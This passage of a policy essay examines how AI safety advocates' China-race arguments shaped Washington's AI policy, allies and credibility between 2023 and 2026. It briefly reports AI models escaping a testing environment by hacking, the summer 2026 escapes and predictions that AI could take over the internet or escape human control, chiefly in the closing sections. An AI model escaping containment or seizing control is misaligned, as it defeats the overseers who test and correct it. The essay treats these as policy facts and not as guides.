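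The idea that AGI was imminent mattered less to the people who used the race with China to argue against regulation in 2025. One White House adviser called imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology instead of China's, which is a contest for customers. An official can believe that without any contact with people in AI safety.

Advocates may also have made the argument more respectable. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who heads a company founded out of concern for safety, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. Opposing a pause is very different from opposing tests, and Amodei's company later supported the May 2026 order. But opponents of tests can use the same reasoning, arguing that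 even the shorter delay caused by testing would help adversaries.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go much further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accusing both the companies and "AI safety" organisations of using a supposed arms race to justify lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They worry most that armed forces will put unreliable models into weapons and other systems where a mistake can kill people.

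Khlaaf and Myers West point out that during the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways of deciding how much risk the public should bear from nuclear power. This example is a good reply to anyone who says that a race leaves no room for safety standards. The charge against safety organisations is harder to assess. Khlaaf and Myers West group them with the companies as "AI technologists", so it isn't clear how much the organisations contributed on their own.

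By May 2026, association with safety advocates seems to have hurt a proposal more than it helped in parts of the White House. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who explained the postponement by saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. Sacks evidently didn't need safety advocates to endorse his argument.

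### The reply that safety rules are cheap

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, accepts that America is in an AI race with China but denies that safety rules would make it lose. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates the cost of such rules. Alexander starts from America's tenfold advantage in computing power, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. He then considers the rules that advocates were proposing, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly required the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

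Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, on budgets that Alexander put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. Training OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add a thousandth. People who worked at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for what advocates were likely to ask for next, namely outside audits and chips that report their location. If America can train a model 10 times as large as China's best, and its training then costs 2 per cent more, the advantage becomes

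10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Selling chips to China would make far more difference. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government allowed sales of advanced chips, America would add only about twice as much.

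Alexander therefore thinks that people who oppose safety rules because of China, but support selling it chips, can't be motivated mainly by the race with China. Sacks is his chief example. Sacks answers that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than having China learn to make its own, so the two positions are at least compatible. The same objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's submission, which opposed state safety rules but supported keeping strict controls on chips for China.

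Alexander also suspects that some safety rules would help America in the race. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their model weights, and better protection keeps out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder.

Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, agreed with most of this but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objects that compliance slows down the whole company, not just the staff who handle it. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but they slow the business down by much more than 2.5 per cent. Facebook presumably thinks the delay is worth it. Rules also tend to grow, as they did for banks after 2008 and for airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

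Krishnan also worries about China. Alexander believes the Chinese government is content to stay a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. Krishnan replies that the government could change its mind, and that it has often moved money quickly when it saw an opportunity.

Krishnan offers no estimate of how much safety rules would slow a developer, and a legal department is a loose comparison. But the objection is right that speed matters more than money here. If every new American model had to wait 90 days for a government review, the delay would equal between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of one to two years, far more than 2 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the company kept training its next model during the wait, because the review would then delay sales more than research. Alexander's figures are a good answer to complaints about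 laws like SB 53, but not to complaints about a long compulsory review, a licensing system or an American pause.

Alexander and Abiri both defend safety rules, but they hold nearly opposite views of America's lead over China. Alexander thinks the lead is big enough that America can give up some of it for safety, while Abiri thinks it too short-lived to be worth giving up safety for. The argument against rules is most persuasive between these two cases, when America has a valuable lead that a few months' delay could erase. OpenAI described the situation this way in 2025, when it told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

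Opponents of rules also tend to assume that there would be no delay without them. Alexander expected the opposite, because governments overreact after a scare and a small rule now might prevent a drastic one later. Frazier and Rozenshtein made a similar prediction five days after the cancelled signing. In June, with no safety statute in force, the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 away from every customer for almost three weeks. But Trump had signed the voluntary order ten days before the letter, so a mild rule on paper didn't prevent the drastic response.

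## The cost in credibility and in allies

Critics say that by talking about China, safety advocates lost credibility about both their aims and their facts, and drove away people who would otherwise have campaigned with them. An advocate can lose one kind of credibility without losing the other. A senator might, for example, accept an advocate's figures on chip smuggling but suspect that the advocate really wants to stop AI altogether.

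### Advice on winning a race that nobody should run

One accusation is that safety advocates are inconsistent, telling officials that America must win the AI race and one another that nobody should be racing. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI blog is widely read in the safety movement, came close to doing both in one post. In May 2025 the Trump administration had just scrapped the AI Diffusion Framework and was keen to sell chips to the Gulf states. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Mowshowitz warned that these chips would end up in China. He argued that if America was going to put winning first, it should at least try to win, and called the government "determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning the AI race".

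Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied underneath that this was "a bizarre pair of claims". Ngo thought it showed a common mistake in the safety movement, "jumping down the slippery slope". People who reason about AI in the abstract can see why rival powers might slide into a race, so when a government races badly, they feel almost offended and want to correct it, even if the mistake makes everyone safer. Ngo admitted to a similar urge when a kind shopkeeper charges less than the market price, and told an old joke about an engineer at the guillotine who, after the blade has jammed twice and spared the two people ahead of him, starts explaining what is wrong with it.

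A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz on logical grounds. Some officials believe America should build superintelligence quickly, before China does, but oppose making it harder for China to get advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon, but he believes that chip restrictions follow from that view too. He can therefore show these officials that their own belief implies chip restrictions, and win them over to the policy, without pretending to share the belief.

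The logic is sound. Mowshowitz was also open about his aims, writing in the same post that he disagreed with putting the race ahead of human survival. But a busy staffer may well forget that the argument was conditional and remember only that even people who fear AI want America to win. The argument also works by making officials better at racing.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, welcomed most American blunders that slowed AI down. Ruthenis thought Chinese developers tended to follow others and had little wish to race towards AGI unless American companies started the race. Ruthenis conceded that keeping chips in Western hands might one day make it easier to enforce a ban on AGI research, but thought a few more years before AGI arrived would be worth more. All three had much the same fears about AI but disagreed about whether to help Washington compete.

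Even one careless sentence can mislead readers about facts. In August 2023 a safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety to complain that its newsletter had described China as trying to preserve its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. The researcher objected that no single actor called "China" was doing all of this. Companies were competing for chips, and Google worried far more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. Nvidia, an American company, was working around American rules to sell to Chinese companies. The researcher argued that writing as if two nations were fighting over chips would encourage readers to think in terms of us and them, and to overlook agreements that could benefit both sides.

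The researcher was partly right. Beijing did subsidise the chip industry, so a reader could fairly attribute that part to the state, but attributing the smuggling and bulk buying to it needed separate evidence. The difference matters in Congress because legislators will respond differently to a hostile government than to traders breaking the law for money. The complaint drew little attention at first, and there is no sign that the newsletter hurt the Center in Washington. The researcher, who admired most of the Center's work, later took a job at the British government's AI Safety Institute.

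### Suspicions about money and motives

Attacks on the advocates' motives did far more public damage than arguments on forums. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described close personal ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Politico also found signs of secrecy. Jeff Alstott had asked recipients of his plan for licensing AI developers to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

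David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, suspected that the Horizon fellowships were meant to disguise who paid the fellows. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a nominally separate foundation. Horizon denied choosing fellows for their beliefs, but Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity.

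Other critics thought the advocates were wrong about the danger itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called their worries "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the advocates would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She added that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench monopolies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that the proposed rules would burden only companies with vast resources, since smaller ones weren't building such dangerous systems.

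Critics could have made all of these charges even if the advocates had talked only about extinction and never mentioned China, and some would have been easier to make.

Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the same money and movement, and reused a quotation about conflicts of interest from Politico's article. But its main example was now export controls, which brought China into the story. One Horizon fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both then received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also quoted Jason Matheny telling a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's work had "informed new export controls and a key executive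 action".

Critics would probably have written about Horizon anyway, but the China argument had given them a policy to investigate, one that cost Nvidia a great deal of money. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some doubted the whole case for catastrophe. The support for controls was also public. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)" had been asking for measures including chip controls and transparency laws. He wrote that these had "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer product.

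Politicians and investors on the right prefer to accuse safety advocates of "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to adopt rules that suit it and hamper its competitors. David Sacks used the phrase about proposals Amodei published in November 2026, according to Axios. Raji had made nearly the same complaint from the left in 2023. Any company that asks for regulation of its own industry will face this accusation, whatever its position on China. But Anthropic's position on China makes the suspicion easier to sustain, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, while safety rules may burden its smaller American competitors more than Anthropic itself.

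In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames others for the loss of trust. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", talking about AI in language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that this made a backlash inevitable. The explanation is convenient for Amodei, who has argued loudly for an American lead, but it fits what critics were objecting to at the time. Venkatasubramanian complained about *Terminator*, and the source who explained Trump's postponement of the May 2026 order complained about "doomers", but neither complained about hostility to China.

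### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the dangers could keep up. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months if developers didn't agree to slow down. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Few people expect a China hawk to make such a request, so the reactions give some idea of how his hawkishness had helped and hurt him.

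In the same essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep blocking sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without giving up their lead.

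This is consistent with the "entente" strategy Amodei had set out in 2024, but it makes the slowdown depend on China. American companies with a nine-month lead could delay by up to nine months, but the slowdown would have to end if Chinese companies closed the gap, however dangerous the models had become. Beijing would also be cooperating in an arrangement designed to keep it behind.

The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, said in an editorial the next day that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Asked about it on the Monday, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Relations were already tense. The previous week the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities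 of American models, and China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's essay asked China to accept restrictions that applied only to China. He could cite the weapons limits that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while denying each other technology, but those agreements limited both sides.

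The official replies addressed what Amodei had written that weekend, but others brought up his earlier record. On 20 September the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) summarised a Guardian article under a headline that translates as "'Can't let China catch up': America's AI giants are growing more hawkish". The summary described Amodei as the most prominent promoter of a hard line on China, ahead of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who treat the contest more as a matter of business. It also told Chinese readers that AI safety advocates and neoconservatives had formed a strange alliance out of a shared fear of China, which was very useful material for any Chinese official who wanted to dismiss AI safety as an American tactic.

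Critics at home found the essay inconsistent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but asked what it meant to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. Amodei's answer is that a lead gives careful developers time to solve that problem, but he was asking for a slowdown because those developers had been using up that time.

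The reaction on the right reveals more about whether hawkishness can protect a safety proposal. Amodei had argued for an American lead for years, so if that record could protect any such proposal, it should have protected his. On 13 September Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) endorsed the president's instincts in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the opinion site UnHerd. Both accepted Amodei's long-held premise that it matters enormously who is ahead, but concluded from it that America should not slow down, and neither objected that he had changed his mind about China.

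One case isn't conclusive, and the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic makes this one harder to interpret. Trump might have rejected a slowdown just as quickly if a company he liked had proposed it. But there is no sign that Amodei's record made the proposal easier for Trump to accept.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

The quarrel over the essay didn't stop the two governments from talking. A week later American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Xi Jinping then visited Washington for three days, and on 25 September the White House announced two results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents.

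The White House said that the U.S. and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". The American phrase here means AI in general, and doesn't imply that either president is worried about systems that far exceed human abilities.

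The agreement is thin as a safety measure. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level talks as an attempt to stabilize relations for the long term. Beijing described the new dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

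Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a fuller account in a November speech, ahead of another meeting between the two presidents planned for Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead.

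The agreement is evidence against the most pessimistic prediction about the China argument, that Beijing would refuse to discuss safety while Washington was trying to hold back China's AI industry. Beijing agreed to talk while the chip controls, though weaker than before, were still in force. The agreement doesn't show that Beijing trusts American safety advocates, because Bessent and Trump made the deal, and Trump had sold China better chips than his predecessor would have allowed and treated Xi with conspicuous warmth. Neither government has yet accepted a limit on its own developers, the step at which Lee's question would become hard to avoid.

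The Center for American Progress, a U.S. think tank, had asked for more two days before Amodei's essay. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments, "despite global competition", to work out how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. It argued for cooperation without denying the rivalry.

### Allies lost and strained

The anti-war left is the clearest loss. Its members distrust large technology companies and don't object in principle to regulating them, so they might have supported rules on frontier developers. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* explains why they did not. Most critics of effective altruism had focused on its effects at home, such as biased algorithms, but Jacobin argued that the movement had done its worst damage by escalating "economic hostility toward China". The article claimed that CSET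 had, by every indication, carefully directed the October 2022 chip controls.

That overstates CSET's role in the controls. But this objection, unlike most of those in Politico, would not have existed without the China argument. Jacobin's writers probably would not have become allies even without that argument, because they also saw effective altruism as a billionaires' project with too much faith in numbers.

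By 2026 the left's hostility had shifted towards the companies and the government. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) blamed "China threat" hysteria for a "breakneck" and unregulated build-out of AI. Many safety advocates would agree, except those who had helped make the case for the race.

Researchers who study the harms of present-day AI were estranged from safety advocates before China became part of the argument. In 2023, Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought the advocates had the wrong priorities and would distract Congress, a kind of disagreement that a coalition can tolerate. In 2025, the AI Now Institute made a harsher charge, that safety organisations were using a supposed arms race to lower standards. Advocates can answer the first complaint by supporting privacy rules as well as tests for catastrophic risks, but the second is harder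 to answer while they are still telling the Pentagon that it has to stay ahead.

Chinese advocates of safeguards may have lost the most, although the evidence about them is indirect. Some people in authority in China take AI risk seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But in Lin (2026), *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy and saw the fear of losing control as an American problem. Anyone in Beijing who wants to slow these developers down has to explain why an American company that makes the same argument also wants to cut off China's supply of chips.

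Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention while safety and long-term risks risked being pushed aside. The Global Times published the remark because it suited the Chinese government, but many American safety researchers would say the same. Beijing would have resented the chip controls even if no safety advocate had supported them. But the advocates linked the controls to AI safety, which gave Chinese officials a reason to be suspicious of both.

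The China argument caused more strain than departures within the safety movement. Ngo, Ruthenis and the newsletter's critic all still cared about AI risk, and Ngo's complaint was a comment under a blog post. Others disagreed more publicly. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, published in Fortune just before the summit, Chris Hyams (2026) wrote that both countries should treat AI safety as a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports candidates who favour rules on AI. Some of the money behind AI regulation therefore now comes from a group with a board member who argues against the race.

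### Allies gained

In return, safety advocates gained Republican allies. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, even though the programme began with money from a Democratic donor's foundation. While one of the nine worked for Jim Banks of Indiana, Banks's office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China and the gaps in export controls. Banks later sponsored the GAIN AI Act. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it.

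Banks and Warren agree on very little, and it is hard to think of another AI issue that would have brought them together in 2025. Their alliance was a real gain for chip controls. But someone who opposes Nvidia on chip controls will not necessarily support testing American models. Someone who sees AI as a weapon, as Banks does, may well want his own side to have more of it. Nathaniel Moran went from the Select Committee to sponsoring a kill switch for American systems, but few of the committee's other Republicans have followed him.

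Winning over China hawks while losing allies on the left looked like a better trade in 2025 than it does now. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress then, so a hawkish senator could help a bill more than writers for the left-wing magazine Jacobin could. Democrats will control Congress in January 2027, and the groups that distrusted the China argument will have more allies there.

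### The letter of 16 September 2026

A letter to Senate leaders provides some evidence of how lasting the damage was. In it, on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, 20 organisations and five individuals asked for binding federal safety standards on advanced AI. They wanted the government to set the standards, independent auditors to check the models, and states to remain free to go further.

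The safety movement was well represented among the signers, with the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter had caused offence in 2023. Other signers included the consumer groups Public Citizen and Consumer Reports; Common Sense Media, which is concerned with children; the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage; and Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group that has campaigned against America's long wars.

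In 2023 Venkatasubramanian could call the danger science fiction and expect much of the left to agree. Three years later, consumer groups signed a letter describing "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In return, the safety groups accepted a letter that also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones and mentioned protecting children from chatbots, an issue that mattered more to some of the other signers than loss of control did.

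The joint letter shows that consumer and family groups would still work with safety organisations, whatever the China argument had done to relations between them by 2024 or 2025. But the summer's escapes and the whistleblowers had made cooperation much easier, and a joint letter requires very little of its signers. AI Now didn't sign, though perhaps only because nobody asked it to. The letter also doesn't show what people in China think.

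The signers mentioned national security once, in the same sentence as the future of American communities, and never mentioned China. An organisation that had spent years telling Washington to stay ahead of China could join this coalition without retracting that argument, but it had to make its case to the Senate on other grounds.

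## What policymakers came to believe AI risk is

Officials who listened to safety advocates could have concluded that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, or that losing the AI race to China is dangerous. An official who drew only the second conclusion will support safety measures that don't slow the US down, but has little reason to worry about models built in the US.

### What members of Congress have said

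The broadest evidence comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, an amateur survey posted on a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. The survey used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, to search the web for public statements on AI by every current member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on China.

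Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The author named 21 of the remaining members as taking AGI seriously.

| Main concern, in the author's judgement | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
|---|---|---|
| Only or mainly losing the race with China | Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Bruce Westerman, Nancy Mace, Eric Burlison, Pete Ricketts | Elissa Slotkin |
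| Safety, but still very focused on China | Nathaniel Moran | |
| Safety | Josh Hawley | Bernie Sanders, Richard Blumenthal, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Ted Lieu, Donald Beyer, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda |
| Safety to some extent, or possibly | Mike Rounds, Dan Crenshaw | Chris Murphy |

Fourteen of the 21 had voiced at least some concern about safety, while seven cared only or mainly about the race. Those seven were six of the ten Republicans and one of the ten Democrats. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Guthrie's view matters more than most because he chairs a committee.

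Members who had said little about AGI still talked about China. GPT-4o scored each member from 0 to 100 on how much China shaped their views on AI, where 0 meant not at all, 50 meant it was one reason among several, and 100 meant it was the only reason. The author concluded that most members had China in mind when they spoke about AI, and that the most conservative members were more likely to focus only on China.

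These scores are rough. A language model can give different scores when asked the same question twice. The author tried to reduce this problem by averaging the scores GPT-4o was likely to give, and found at least one small mistake when spot-checking results and quotations. Tokuda's place in the table rests on very few statements. The survey also came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some members' minds.

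Even a perfect record of what members said wouldn't show what they believed. One reader of the survey, who had recently started working in politics, warned that a politician can express concern about something and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Talking about China is also easy for members of both parties. In January 2026, Blake Moore complained that the phrase about winning the race had become commonplace, because he worried that it no longer led to any strategy. If almost everybody uses the phrase, it is also weak evidence of what any one member thinks.

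Voters may care less about the AI race than their representatives do. Roll Call cites a RAND survey from the spring of 2025 in which 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". In a Quinnipiac University poll the following March, 80 per cent said they were concerned about AI. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but the Quinnipiac result suggests that many constituents would have agreed with a member of Congress who voiced concern about AI.

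Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Lieu has a computer science degree and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. They may have learned something from safety advocates, but they did not need an argument about China to get them interested in AI or to understand how it might go wrong.

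### What officials said in private and in public

The most striking evidence of what the Biden White House believed is a report of private conversations. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but "basically said" that "nothing else matters" and that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

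That sentence is the journalists' paraphrase of people they didn't name, and the word "basically" makes it imprecise. It fits the chip controls and the wish of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, for as large a lead as possible. It fits the 2023 executive order much less well, because officials who cared only about China would probably not have made American developers report whether their models could evade human control.

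Sullivan's comments in the same article were broader. He feared that AI would give many more people access to lethal weapons, destroy jobs and spread misinformation, and he thought Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework. Five days earlier, a reporter had asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He said that China and Russia were the easy answers but chose the speed and scale of AI's effects, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A year later, Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) argued that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers.

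At first, Trump's officials said less about those dangers. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's attitude in spring 2026. Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) reported that the administration was realising it might need more guardrails than it had thought. But in the same week, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) found that the White House still saw beating China as "an existential priority".

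Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling both AI policy and economic relations with China, tried to connect AI safety with competition against China. In May 2026 he said the two countries would agree on some kind of AI safety protocol, but that this was possible only because America was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, quotes his reasoning that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

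Bessent therefore took safety seriously enough to negotiate about it. But in his view, America's lead made the safety talks possible, so giving up any of that lead for the sake of safety would endanger the talks. He could support exchanging test methods with Beijing, as he did that November, but it is hard to see how he could support a slowdown.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, had gone further in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

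The commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give the equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of others in suppliers' queues. Neither step would help keep the resulting system under control.

The commission was also vague about what it wanted the country to build. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, but then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is closer to superintelligence, the kind of system safety advocates most fear losing control of.

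Two commissioners explained the proposal in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios asked whether they had considered that people might lose control of AGI. "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," said Michael Kuiken. He said he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", but accepted that the country would have to confront risks along the way.

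Asked whether anybody could control AGI, Kuiken talked mainly about who should have it. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, then said that the lack of regulation didn't yet concern him. He would worry more if America were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Both men had heard of loss of control and neither dismissed it, but they treated it as something to deal with after the country had committed itself to the race.

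There is no sign that Congress funded the project, but the recommendation gave people who spoke of an AGI race an official document to cite.

### How the danger changed its meaning

Sullivan's warning shows how easily part of a message can be lost. Axios had summarised it as uncertainty about both whether AI would lead to catastrophe and whether China or America would prevail. Later that month, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said Sullivan had talked about "the catastrophic risk in losing this contest". Sullivan did want America to win, but the commentary left out his concern that AI itself could lead to catastrophe.

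*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they predict. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect superintelligent AI to escape human control. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect it to give whoever builds it first overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the international order or wiping anyone out.

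According to both the extinction and dominance doctrines, AI will soon take over AI research, progress will then accelerate sharply, and the result will be far more powerful than anything people have built before. The doctrines differ mainly on whether the builders will be able to control it. An official can therefore hear a briefing on loss of control, accept everything except the claim that control will fail, and leave believing the dominance doctrine. That official will see the advocate's evidence of how powerful AI will be as a reason to build it first.

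Policymakers' understanding of the danger can shift from an AI system nobody controls to one China controls without anyone making a factual error. A China hawk is likely to find the second danger more plausible, because governments have long experience with rivals that have powerful weapons and none with weapons that have their own aims. Washington also knows how to fund a response to the second danger.

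The fear of a Chinese superintelligence can narrow further to a concern about sales. Sullivan recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen had urged him to think about whether the world's AI applications would run on "American rails", which Sullivan considered a fair point. By September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defined victory in the race by saying that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). This view is closer to the replacement doctrine. If AI is mainly a product, America gains when a customer in Brazil chooses an American model, whether or not anyone can be sure what later models will do.

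Mythos revived the idea that AI is dangerous, but in a form security officials already understood. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, treated the race with China as a race to find software flaws, in which even a small lead mattered. He said that if America had a better model for six days, it could find and fix the holes in its software, but if China had the model first, it would have six days to exploit them.

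Congressional committees discussed AI risk in the same terms. On 4 June a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing titled "The AI Security Landscape". The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, opened his testimony by stressing the need to understand how frontier AI affects the resilience of America's networks and critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). This emphasis suited a committee whose job is to protect those systems. The word "safety" had been removed from the AI Safety Institute's name a year earlier.

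Each version of the danger suggests a different remedy.

| What the official fears | What the official asks | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A system nobody controls | Can its developers stop or correct it? | Tests for loss of control; limits on building it |
| A system China controls | Who will build it first? | Chip controls; faster American development |
| A world that runs on Chinese AI | Whose products do people use? | Exports; fewer rules at home |
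| A cyber vulnerability | Who will find the flaw first? | Early access for defenders; patches |

Concern about cyberattacks can still lead officials back to the risk of losing control of AI. When OpenAI's models hacked their way out of a testing environment, the escape was both a cyber incident and a failure of control. Stronger barriers might have contained the models, but a patch fixes only a known vulnerability. It doesn't explain why the models looked for a way out or show whether they will look for another.

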